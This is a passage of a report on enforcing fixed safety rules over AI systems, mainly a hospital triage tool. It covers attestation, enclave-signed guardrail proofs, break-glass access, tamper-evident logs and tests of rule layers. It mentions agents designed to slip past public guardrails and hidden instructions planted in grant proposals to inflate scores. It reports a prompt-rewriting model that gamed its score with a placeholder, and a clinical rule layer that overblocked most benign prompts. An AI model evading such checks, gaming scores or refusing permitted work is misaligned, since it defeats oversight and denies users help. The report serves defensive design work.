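The filters aren't suited to enforcing a clinical rule. They look for content such as harmful material, forbidden topics and sensitive personal information. AWS advertises that they block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, so at least 12% gets through. Central enforcement doesn't support AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which test answers against formal logic and come closest to a fixed rule. A hospital would have to write the low-pressure rule as separate code and copy only AWS's division of authority.

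That division binds a hospital only if someone else controls the management account. A hospital that opens its own AWS organisation controls that account and can remove the policy at any time. AWS is offering a limited number of customers an arrangement in which AWS manages the top-level policies and the customer's project owners can't change them. An AI vendor could do something similar by keeping the management account and giving each hospital a member account.

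### Remote attestation: no key without the approved layer

When the checker runs on the hospital's own machine, an outsider needs a way to find out which software is there. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the general scheme. One machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and another party decides whether to trust the machine. One example in the document is a healthcare system that sends patient records to a computer only after confirming that the computer is in a good state.

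For the triage tool, the vendor could run the verifier and make the AI model depend on the result:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Together, the hashes form a measurement, m.
2. The verifier sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't answer with an old report.
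3. The security hardware puts m and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate. It also compares m with m*, the measurement of the approved version.
5. If the signature is valid, the random number is the right one and m = m*, the verifier releases a key that unlocks the model. It encrypts this key so that only the approved program can read it.

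Releasing the key last makes this useful against the machine's owner. A hospital that replaces the checker doesn't get the key, and it can't run the model without it. It can still remove the rule by switching everything off, but then it loses the tool too.

If the checker reads the pressure limit from a settings file after the machine computes the measurement m, lowering that limit to 55 leaves m unchanged, so designers have to include the file in the measurement or make the checker reject unsigned files. Legitimate updates do change m, so the vendor has to register the new value first. Otherwise, a hospital that installs a security update will find its triage tool locked after the next restart.

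### Proof-of-Guardrail

Start-up attestation lets an outsider check a machine but not any one decision it makes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attach a proof to individual responses. They consider a developer who runs an AI agent as an online service and claims to filter its answers, but whose users cannot check this. A hospital that claims to run the low-pressure rule is in much the same position as that developer.

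The construction uses a public program f, which contains the guardrail g and handles everything that passes into and out of the agent. The developer runs f inside an enclave, which measures it at start-up. Only then does f load the developer's private agent A, which nobody outside needs to see. For a user's input x, the agent and the guardrail together produce a response:

r = g(x, A)

The program then computes a hash of the input and the response, d = Hash(x, r), and the hardware signs a document containing m and d. To check the document, the user computes the expected m from the published code of f, recomputes d and verifies the signature. The value of m will not match if the developer has changed the guardrail, and d will not match if they have edited the response afterwards.

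Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model and AWS enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. These tests show that the software works as designed, but nobody attacked the enclave itself, so they don't show how well the software would withstand a skilled insider.

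Running inside the enclave made each measured task 25% to 38% slower. A check by Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, but their four percentages average 30%. The times varied so much between runs that neither average is precise. Producing the signed document added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. These delays would not matter in a decision about sending a patient home.

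The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, 18.5 times as much, because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in the enclave's memory. Running it all the time would cost roughly $1,700 a year, which a hospital could easily afford.

Jin and colleagues say developers shouldn't advertise the proof as a proof of safety, because the guardrail may run exactly as promised and still be wrong. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its "unsafe" verdicts were mistaken. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. A flaw in f could let the agent bypass the check from inside the enclave. Users also have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

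In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, so the signed document proves that f requested a safety verdict but not how those servers reached it. In the version for chat services, the document also omits the user's input, so it shows that a response passed the guardrail but not which question the response answered. A hospital couldn't accept that omission, because an approved "discharge" must be tied to the right patient and her latest readings.

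A simple clinical rule would avoid some of these problems, because it needs no outside model and clever wording can't change its result. The signed document would still confirm only the pressure reading that reached the enclave.

### Break-glass access

A locked rule will eventually be wrong while patients are waiting. A new monitor might report pressure in the wrong units, so that the tool escalates every patient, or a major accident might leave no senior doctor free to answer. Break-glass access lets staff pass a block in an emergency, and the system records each use for someone to review afterwards. Patients may come to harm if this access is too difficult to use, but staff will use it every day if it is too easy.

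Who may bypass a safety rule should depend on how much the bypass allows. A clinician who needs to bypass a block for one patient should be able to do so alone and immediately. AWS, which offers multi-party approval, says it may be a poor choice for operations that can't wait. Suspending the rule for the whole department is closer to a configuration change, so it should require two people, at least one of them from outside the hospital. Both need to be reachable at night. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and Microsoft tells administrators to contact an approver directly about urgent changes.

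The emergency route shouldn't depend on the system that has failed. AWS applies this principle to backups by letting a customer who has lost access to its accounts ask a team of trusted people to approve the recovery. The request can come from an account outside the customer's organisation. As AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes, team members receive the request by email, and the approval session closes when enough of them have voted or the time runs out. A hospital could keep a similar list of people who can suspend the triage rule from outside its network.

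Emergency access should also end automatically, because a rule that someone has to remember to restore could stay off for months. Permission for a single patient can expire with that patient's order. A department-wide suspension might last four hours, after which the signed rule takes effect again unless the approvers extend the suspension.

When a user overrides the safety layer, the system should immediately alert someone the user can't overrule. If the user suspends the layer, that might be the vendor's safety team or the hospital group's head office. The audit log should also record the event, preferably in a hash-chained form that reveals later edits.

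Emergencies are harder to handle when the network or the vendor is down. If losing the connection relaxed the rule, anyone at the hospital could relax it by unplugging the network cable. A disconnected layer should therefore keep applying the last signed rules and save its notices until the connection returns. The vendor could also leave the hospital a few sealed codes, each of which suspends the rule once for a fixed time.

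With attestation, the vendor has to decide how long a released key stays valid. A 24-hour key keeps the tool running through an overnight outage, but during that time the vendor can't withdraw a faulty rule from a machine that has gone offline. A one-hour key shortens that delay, but a short outage at the vendor would stop the triage tool at every hospital. Staff would then have to assess patients without it, which they will do better if they have practised.

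### One key, many hospitals

Locking local administrators out means that one mistake or one stolen account can affect every hospital at once. An attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, that began on 11 March 2026 shows how far the damage can spread, although it involved no AI system. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, the attackers probably got into the company's Intune console, where they reportedly used the ordinary remote-wipe function to erase its devices. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* reports that they wiped almost 80,000 devices within a few hours through one compromised administrator account. The attackers claimed more than 200,000. Techzine's *Major warning* reports that the disruption delayed medical procedures.

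A thief with sole control of a central rule key could do comparable harm by lowering the blood pressure limit in every hospital or blocking every discharge.

An honest mistake can affect just as many sites. AWS warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier in a central policy will make every Bedrock call fail across the organisation the policy covers. It advises customers to start with a few accounts. A vendor could likewise try a new triage rule at one hospital before sending it to the rest.

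After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged American organisations to tighten the settings of their central management systems. Its advice, quoted in Help Net Security's *Secure endpoint management systems immediately, CISA urges* (2026), included requiring a second administrator to approve high-impact changes, which would make a single stolen account much less useful. Stryker said its connected beds and stretchers were unaffected because they run independently of its network. An override layer that keeps its last signed rules on site would have some of the same protection, though not against a bad update that someone has signed.

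Giving one party sole signing power is a problem even if nobody steals the key. A vendor might be slow to approve a necessary change, cut a hospital off during a contract dispute, or quietly loosen a rule to please its customers. The natural solution is to split the signing power. Suppose the vendor, the hospital and an outside body each hold a key, and any two of them can sign a change. If each is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are available 99.3% of the time. If only the vendor and the hospital hold keys and both must sign, both are available about 90% of the time.

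But under this scheme, a vendor and its customer could agree to weaken a rule without the outside body. Requiring the outside body's signature for every change prevents that, but lowers the availability of a change to just under 95%. A sensible compromise is to require the signature only when a change loosens a safety limit. People would have to decide in advance which direction counts as looser, which is easy for the low-pressure rule and much harder for a rule about custody.

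### What each mechanism removes and still trusts

Even together, these mechanisms leave some ways to weaken the layer. Staff can enter wrong readings or make decisions without the tool. The people who hold the keys can collude, and enclaves can have hardware flaws. The evidence for the commercial mechanisms is also limited, since Microsoft and AWS document what their products are meant to do but not how often customers misconfigure them. In the table, "local" means the hospital and its staff.

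| Mechanism | Local power it removes | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | Changing settings, installing software, controlling the machine and its keys | The vendor, the network, the readings the hospital sends |
| Separate locked device | Changing settings, installing software | The device's casing and an order system that requires its signature |
| Enclave on the hospital's machine | Altering the checker unnoticed, reading its keys | The chip maker or cloud provider, the incoming data |
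| Bounds on thresholds | Setting a limit outside the agreed range | Whoever chose the range, the software that enforces it |
| Two-person approval | Changing a rule alone | The approvers' independence, whoever manages their accounts |
| Signed rule files with version numbers | Installing an altered or outdated rule | The key-holder, the start-up checks |
| Organisation-level policy | Loosening a rule from within a member account | The management account, the cloud provider |
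| Remote attestation with key release | Running the model without the approved layer | The hardware maker, the verifier, the quality of the approved software |
| Signed proof for each response, as in Jin and colleagues | Falsely claiming that a check ran | The cloud provider, outside services, the accuracy of the check |
| Break-glass access | None: it gives a power back for a limited time | The person who uses it, the people who review it |

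## Audit logs: how tampering is made visible

When a doctor bypasses a safety rule, someone has to review the decision later, relying on the audit log. The hospital usually keeps that log, so it can rewrite the evidence of its own conduct. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop an operator from altering or destroying records in its custody, and aim instead to ensure that outsiders can detect such tampering.

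### What a record should hold

A useful record lets a reviewer reconstruct the decision without asking the people who made it. For the woman with low blood pressure, it might look like this:

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Case 301, hash of the stored readings | Rerun the rule on the same data |
| Model version | Model 4.2 | Tell whether a model update changed the results |
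| Rule version | Rule file 12, limit 65 mmHg for 15 minutes | Notice a loosened limit |
| Raw model output | "Discharge" | See what the rule replaced |
| Override | Low-pressure rule, "escalate" | Count how often each rule acts |
| Final action | Discharged at 14:22 | Compare the advice with what happened |
| Bypass and reason | Dr A, "bed needed" | Question the person responsible |

Staff need only the final version, so the model's raw output is easy to lose. Without that output, nobody can tell whether the model or a person introduced an error. This has been a problem with AI-written police reports because Axon's Draft One has not kept its original drafts.

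The tool should also write an entry when no rule fires. If it logs only overrides, a reviewer can't tell whether a rule has stopped working or no patient needed it that week. With an entry for every check, the reviewer can see, for example, that the low-pressure rule ran 2,000 times last week without firing, and can ask why.

Configuration changes need a separate record. If the pharmacist lowers the limit from 65 to 62, creating rule file 13, the record should give the old and new values, the reason, the test results, who proposed the change, who approved it and when it took effect. It should also cover rule suspensions and changes to the logging itself. A reviewer can then compare this record with the decision log. If the decision log lists a rule file 14 that nobody approved, someone has changed the rules outside the procedure.

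### A chain of three entries

A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones. The software calculates the hash of an entry from its content and the hash before it:

h₁ = Hash(h₀, entry 1)

h₂ = Hash(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = Hash(h₂, entry 3)

The starting value h₀ is a fixed string of zeros. Real hashes are usually 32 bytes long, but the invented ones below have four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
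|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:20, case 301: model "discharge", rule "escalate" | 0000 | 8f21 |
| 2 | 14:22, case 301: Dr A bypasses the escalation, "bed needed" | 8f21 | c40a |
| 3 | 14:31, case 302: model "observe", no override | c40a | 51e7 |

Suppose the woman collapses at home that night, and an administrator changes the reason in entry 2 to "senior doctor saw patient". The hash of entry 2 is now 7b93, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, c40a. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

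An administrator who controls the whole chain can repair it by putting 7b93 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash. The chain is then consistent again, and a computer could rebuild one with a million entries in seconds. But the administrator can't avoid changing the last hash, which goes from 51e7 to 2d68. If someone outside the hospital wrote down 51e7 before the edit, they can show that the log has changed.

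### Copies outside the hospital

The simplest protection is to send every entry to an outside machine as soon as the tool writes it. This copy also preserves the original text if the hospital deletes its own. But the copy contains patient data, and sending it requires a reliable connection.

The hospital can instead send the outsider only a checkpoint, which contains the latest hash, the number of entries and the hospital's signature. Without the signature, the hospital could claim that the outsider had made up the hash 51e7. If two signed checkpoints contradict each other, the outsider can prove that the hospital rewrote its log, but cannot prove what the original entry contained.

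*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a proposed internet standard that is still a work in progress, sets out rules for this arrangement. The operator keeps the entries private and declares the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so a missing checkpoint is a warning. Entries newer than the last checkpoint have no outside protection. If the hospital sends a checkpoint every hour, the administrator has up to an hour, plus any delay before the outsider confirms the checkpoint, to rewrite Dr A's reason without leaving a trace.

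The hospital could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the vendor. Each log would pass every internal check. Security engineers call this a split view, and they use independent witnesses to guard against it. *Witness* (2025), the documentation for open-source witness software, explains that a witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted from a log. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness requires proof that the log has only added entries since then, and signs the checkpoint if the proof is valid. For example, a checkpoint for a log of Google's Pixel phone software carries signatures from two such witnesses as well as the log's own.

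One witness can't rule out a split view. According to a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown it a conflicting version. An outsider who requires signatures from several witnesses is much harder to deceive, because the hospital would have to show all of them the same false log or persuade them to collude.

For the triage tool, the witnesses could be a health authority, another hospital and a patients' organisation. They would see only hashes and the number of entries. Mih does not count a witness that the log's operator runs. The vendor is a doubtful choice too, because it may share the hospital's interest in hiding a mistake.

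### Keys that the machine destroys

Some machines are offline for long periods and can't send regular checkpoints. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses this with a method that security engineers now call forward-secure logging, which protects entries written before an attacker takes over the machine.

The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, A₀. For each entry j, the logging machine does the following:

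1. It extends the hash chain to the new entry, which gives a value Yⱼ.
2. It uses the current key Aⱼ to calculate a seal for Yⱼ, a short code that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = Hash(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds key A₅₀₁ but can't recover the earlier keys, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. They can delete an old entry, such as entry 499, but can't forge the seal for a convincing replacement. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can calculate every key and check every seal.

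Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect log entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because it then records whatever the attacker wants. In a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey repeated that the method works only if the entries are true when the machine writes them.

Forward-secure logging has a serious limitation when a hospital runs its own triage tool, because an administrator with full control from the first day can copy the initial key, A₀, before the machine erases it and forge the entire log later. The method is therefore useful against an outside hacker or an employee who gains access later. To prevent tampering by the hospital itself, the vendor would have to keep the keys in a locked device or an enclave that the hospital can't read.

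Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes. If five hospitals did this every day, none could rewrite last month's log without contradicting the hashes held by the other four. They would not need a central witness, but the protection would be weak if the same head office controlled all five.

### Finding one entry in a million

Checking an old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash requires going through every later entry. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach calculate that this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their tree-structured log needs about 3 kilobytes for the same check.

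In a tree, the software hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single top hash remains. That top hash goes into the checkpoint. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. To confirm that the fourth belongs to the log, an auditor needs the entry and three hashes:

1. Combine the hash of entry 4 with the hash of entry 3.
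2. Combine the result with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. Combine that result with the hash that covers entries 5 to 7, and compare it with the top hash in the checkpoint.

If someone has altered entry 4, the final comparison fails. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The manual for Quipu-Log, a logging program, gives the same figure. A similar proof shows that an old log is the unaltered beginning of a newer one, and for a million entries it takes at most 21 hashes. Witnesses check this second proof before they sign.

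An emergency department that sees 300 patients a day would take about nine years to reach a million decisions, so a simple chain would be fast enough, especially if auditors read the whole log anyway. Trees are more useful to a vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals, or to a patient's lawyer who should receive only that patient's entry. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core.

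Certificate Transparency uses such trees for the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. A log gives the submitter a signed receipt for each certificate, and browsers can reject certificates without one. A hospital's order system could likewise reject any discharge that lacked a receipt from an outside log, which would make unlogged decisions much harder. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could still show different versions to different clients, and they leave the solution to others.

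### What an intact log can miss

All these methods protect entries only after they are written. If staff discharge the woman through the old screen that never calls the tool, there is no entry to protect. Mih makes the same point about an operator who keeps a second, undisclosed log or leaves some records out of the first. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records the hospital keeps for another purpose, such as its bills. If the hospital billed for 9,000 emergency visits and the tool logged 7,400 decisions, someone should explain the other 1,600. There may be a good reason, such as that the tool doesn't cover children.

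False inputs are harder to find. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 82 as 92, the log preserves the wrong number. Other evidence may still expose false entries. The monitor may have stored the original reading, or an unusual number of patients may have recorded pressures just above the limit.

A hash also can't be used to check whether the reason typed for a bypass is true. Dr A could have falsely written "senior doctor saw patient" at 14:22, and the hash would still have been valid. A reviewer would have to check the entry against the senior doctor's shift or the patient's notes.

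Finally, Crosby and Wallach state that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, and that a commitment offers no protection if the operator knows nobody will audit it. Certificate Transparency has an advantage here because website owners have good reason to search the logs for false certificates in their names. A patient may not know that the triage tool exists, so a deployer needs a named outside reviewer with time to do the work, and the reviewer should choose which cases to examine.

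Crosby and Wallach's tree can reduce the work of reviewing a log. The software marks certain entries, such as bypasses, and carries the mark up through the tree. A reviewer can then ask for every bypass in March and receive proof that the list is complete, without reading the thousands of ordinary entries. The proof is reliable only if the software marked each bypass correctly when it wrote the entry.

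### Privacy and retention

A log that nobody can alter is a problem when it contains medical records. Patients or the law may require the hospital to delete data, and a longer log exposes more data if it is stolen. Certificate Transparency publishes its entries, which would be unacceptable for triage decisions.

Mih proposes putting only hashes in the log and keeping the records in ordinary storage. When the hospital deletes a record, its hash remains and the chain stays intact. But a hash alone may not hide what a record says, because anyone with the hash of a blood pressure reading could hash all 60,000 or so possible pairs of values and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the record. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a legal question.

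Encryption can limit who reads the records. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, every entry has its own encryption key, and the trusted machine gives a reviewer only the keys for the types of entry that person may see. Someone reviewing configuration changes could confirm that the whole log is intact without seeing any patient's readings.

Deleting a record still destroys evidence, because an auditor can then confirm that an entry existed at 14:20 but not whether the woman's pressure was 60 or 90. A hospital that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose a very short retention period and describe it as protecting privacy. The period should therefore need the same approvals as the safety limits, last longer than the time patients have to complain, and pause for any case in dispute. Some laws also set a minimum retention period for logs.

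Crosby and Wallach describe a way to check that deletions follow the agreed policy. If the software marks the entries that the hospital must keep, a deleted section leaves behind its hash and its mark. An auditor can then verify that no deleted section contained a protected entry.

### A full record for grant decisions

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) combines many of these methods in a design for public funding agencies. An AI model scores grant proposals, and a human panel makes the final decision. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring criteria secret, because applicants could otherwise tailor their proposals to it. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and criteria it had announced.

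The design produces a signed bundle for each proposal:

1. The agency's software hashes the submitted file. It then removes hidden text and other invisible content, hashes the cleaned version, and reports anything suspicious, such as a hidden instruction to give the maximum score.
2. An enclave starts, and its hardware attests to the program, model, scoring criteria, instructions and settings inside. A verifier outside the agency compares these with a public manifest, which lists hashes of the approved versions without revealing their contents.
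3. The enclave checks the cleaned proposal against its logged hash, hashes the complete input to the model, runs the model and hashes the result.
4. The enclave signs a bundle with all four hashes, the attestation, the model's scores and comments, and a timestamp from an outside authority. The bundle then goes into a tree-structured log.

An auditor can check five things without seeing the model or the criteria: the attestation comes from genuine hardware, the measured software matches the manifest, the scores match their hash, the submitted file matches the one in the agency's submission system, and the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute.

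The panel records its decision separately and logs any disagreement with the AI scores, so an auditor can distinguish what the model recommended from what people decided. The design has no override layer, so a version for triage would have to include the rule file in the attestation and add fields for overrides and bypasses.

Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model can pass all five checks. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the manifest, and would prefer that an independent body keep it. The first step is another weak point because it runs on the agency's own computers, before the enclave is involved. If someone replaces a proposal before the software hashes it, the agency's stored copy and the bundle will still match. An applicant could detect the replacement by hashing their own copy, if the agency gives them the recorded hash to compare.

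The five checks also cannot detect bundles that the agency has thrown away. A language model can give the same proposal different scores on different runs, so an official could repeat the evaluation until they got the score they wanted and log only that run's bundle. To prevent this, the enclave could register each run with an outside witness before it starts the model.

Nobody has yet shown how well the design works. Bicakci reports no implementation, attack tests or speed measurements, and says agencies should measure the overhead in their own systems. Jin and colleagues built and timed their signed proofs, but their enclave sent requests to a large model running elsewhere, whereas Bicakci's has to run the model itself.

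## Controlled tests of rule layers around AI systems

Since 2025, several research groups have tested fixed rules on the outputs or planned actions of language models. Most used invented cases, and they counted how many harmful outputs and how many acceptable ones the rules stopped.

### One rule, line by line

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules about AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Their first example concerns an agent that can send money:

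| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `rule @inspect_transfer` | Names the rule |
| `trigger Transfer` | Runs the rule whenever the agent is about to transfer money |
| `check !is_to_family_member` | Tests whether the recipient is someone outside the family ("!" means "not") |
| `enforce user_inspection` | Pauses the transfer until the user approves or stops it |
| `end` | Closes the rule |

Suppose a user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the agent sends the money. If he is a new colleague, the agent waits for approval. The rule's fourth line could instead stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider. In a triage version, the trigger would be a discharge order, the condition would be a reading below 65 mmHg for 15 minutes, and the preset action would be to page a senior doctor.

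An auditor can read these five lines in a minute, but they don't define who counts as family. A separate function does, so anyone who can edit that function can loosen the rule without changing its text. Adding a condition also loosens a rule, because the software applies the rule only when every condition is true. For example, under one rule in the paper, the software asks for approval when a program fetches a page from an untrusted website and also prints it, so a program that only fetches the page doesn't trigger the rule.

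### Familiar and unfamiliar hazards

Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. According to their results table, the agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false block. Of the 89 programs that the rules didn't flag, 31 had the flaw that the instruction had asked for.

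The rules worked even better with a household robot. Without them, the robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With them it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules, self-driving software obeyed the law in every run of eight situations where it had previously broken traffic rules or got stuck. The checks took milliseconds.

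These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. A hospital has to write its rules before it knows which mistakes a model will make. In another experiment, which comes closer to that situation, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and the researchers tested those rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87% of the risky programs. For the robot, 96% of the stops were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. For traffic, o1 wrote rules without seeing any examples, and they prevented five of the eight violations.

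In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop on unfamiliar cases. Their layer checks an agent's whole plan before the first step. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspent budgets. A separate program searches the details of each step for passwords and sensitive file names, and a small statistical model gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. The layer then allows the plan, blocks it, prompts the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision.

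On 128 invented plans, NEXUS stopped 97 of the 103 unsafe ones and 1 of the 25 safe ones. These plans came from the same templates as the plans used to train the risk score. On 200 plans that the researchers wrote without using the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS interrupted 16 of 35 safe plans. It let through 14% of the unsafe plans according to one table in the paper and 21% according to another. The median check took 0.2 milliseconds.

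The layer wrongly blocked one of 25 safe plans, which is too small a sample to estimate the false-block rate reliably. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. Even at the observed 4%, if only 1% of plans were dangerous, the layer would produce about four false blocks for every correct one.

Hossain and colleagues also tested their system on 564 records from R-Judge, a public test set that other researchers built. The rules alone caught 84% of the unsafe cases, and the full system caught 86%. Much of that gain came from a rule aimed at a failure in the same test set, where an agent gave a guest permanent access to a smart lock although the user had asked for one hour.

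Some harm isn't visible in a plan. AgentHarm, another public test set, pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that often use the same tools. NEXUS flagged about 124 of the 176 harmful tasks and about 120 of the 176 harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The harmful intent was in the user's request, which the researchers had left out of the plan.

Harm can also be spread over several steps. An agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and send the summary to an outside address. On its own, the last step looks like an ordinary network request. NEXUS missed the critical step in all 95 such sessions when it judged each step separately. With a memory of earlier steps, it caught all 95 and allowed 25 harmless sessions. However, the same team wrote both the sessions and the memory rules. The low-pressure rule needs a memory too, because a single reading can't show that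 pressure has been low for 15 minutes.

### Arithmetic in code instead of in the prompt

In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) tested newer models on advice that code can check exactly. They gave 24 difficult investment tasks to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and ran each task three times under each of three sets of instructions. They then used eight fixed tests to check whether the recommended orders were valid, for instance whether the available cash covered them.

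One of these tests checks whether splitting an order raises the fee. The broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order, so a single order of $900 has a fee of $2.50, while two orders of $450 have a combined fee of $5. The test rounds each order up to whole thousands, compares the totals, and rejects the split because it comes to $2,000 instead of $1,000.

With no extra help, GPT-5.5 gave valid orders in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 53%. GPT-5.5 made arithmetic mistakes, while Opus 4.8 often gave no amounts. Explaining the rules in the prompt made little difference (58% and 57%). When code did the fee arithmetic and gave the models the answers, validity rose to 100% and 99%.

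This is good evidence for doing calculations in code, but the improvement came from calculations done before the models answered, not from overruling their answers. A triage tool should likewise calculate the mean pressure itself and give it to the model, and still check the final recommendation.

An AI system can also agree with an expert most of the time and still give invalid advice. In a larger set of 120 scenarios, a simulated adviser matched 94% of the reference policy's investment choices, but only 58% of its runs were valid. A hospital that measures only how often its triage tool agrees with doctors could miss the same kind of problem.

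Barbieri and colleagues audited stored answers and reported no false-block rate or delay. They counted an order as valid if it passed the eight tests, so their study can't show whether a test wrongly rejects a good order.

### Clinical rules that depend on a model's reading

A brief search found no test in which fixed red-flag rules overrule a language model's advice on triage or prescribing. *Medi-Gemma* demonstrates its severity rules on sample clinical workflows. These demonstrations can show that the rules run, but they don't measure how often the rules are right. The closest clinical experiment involves mental-health chatbots.

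In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists correct and finalise four rules for that experiment. One requires the chatbot to include a crisis phone number when the user may be in danger, and another forbids it from giving doses for a medicine it names. The researchers used software to prove that the rules were consistent and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of inputs.

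The rules can't be applied directly to a conversation, so Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, first answers fifteen questions about each exchange, such as whether its context is self-harm. A text search answers a sixteenth question, whether the reply contains 911 or 988, the American emergency and crisis numbers. The rules then turn these answers into a verdict.

For comparison, the same model received the rules in words and judged the replies directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. The AI judge required adding a crisis number to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. The rule layer can't make that mistake, because it uses a text search to determine whether a reply contains a number.

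But the layer was far too cautious. When the model couldn't answer a question, the software assumed the more dangerous answer. The researchers tested it on 500 prompts that resembled dangerous requests but that most models on a safety panel had classified as harmless. The layer blocked 80 of the replies, added a referral to a professional to 364 and left only 56 unchanged. If it had treated unanswered questions as safe, it would have blocked 24. The clinicians saw these results and kept the cautious setting. Lyu and colleagues say the layer isn't ready for use with patients.

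An earlier version had blocked only 30 of the same replies. The team then revised the rules and reworded the questions to the model. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new answers produced 74 blocks, so the rewording caused most of the increase.

Someone who wanted fewer blocks could tamper with the layer by rewording a question or changing the default. All four rules would stay intact, and the consistency proof would still hold. Fixed rules also don't make the whole layer predictable if a model supplies their inputs. When the researchers introduced some randomness into the model's answers, the layer's outcome changed in 37 of 294 conversations, compared with 30 for the AI judge. The low-pressure rule avoids this problem because it reads a number from the patient record, but a rule about whether a patient seems confused probably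 wouldn't.

### Putting a mechanical check above an AI judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a rejection by a mechanical check should overrule an AI judge's approval, never the reverse. The argument comes from systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to improve its score. In an early version, the rewriting model replaced an entire set of grading criteria with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the resulting answers, so it recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

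The later version checks each change in three stages:

1. Fixed checks limit the number of edits, search for forbidden instructions and test whether the prompt still works. A failure here is final.
2. An AI judge reviews the change and can reject it.
3. The software applies the change, measures performance again and undoes the change if the result is worse.

Over about fifty rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and the judge's review but then made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only a new measurement exposed the problem, which is a good reason to test new triage limits on stored cases, as ClinGuard requires.

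Two of the 13 rejections were arguably false blocks. The rewriting model's instructions allowed three examples per change, but the fixed check, whose limit was set in a different file, allowed only one.

Wahi's evidence is weak. The paper is a field report without a control group, and it covers one family of models and mostly small test sets. It also deals with changes to prompts, not advice to people. Putting the fixed check first is sensible because it adds almost no overhead, but nobody has measured how much harm that order prevents.

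### What rules and learned checkers miss

A learned classifier estimates risk from patterns in earlier examples, while an AI judge reads the case and gives a verdict. Two of the studies compare such checkers with fixed rules on the same cases:

| Cases | Checker | Harmful cases caught | Acceptable cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
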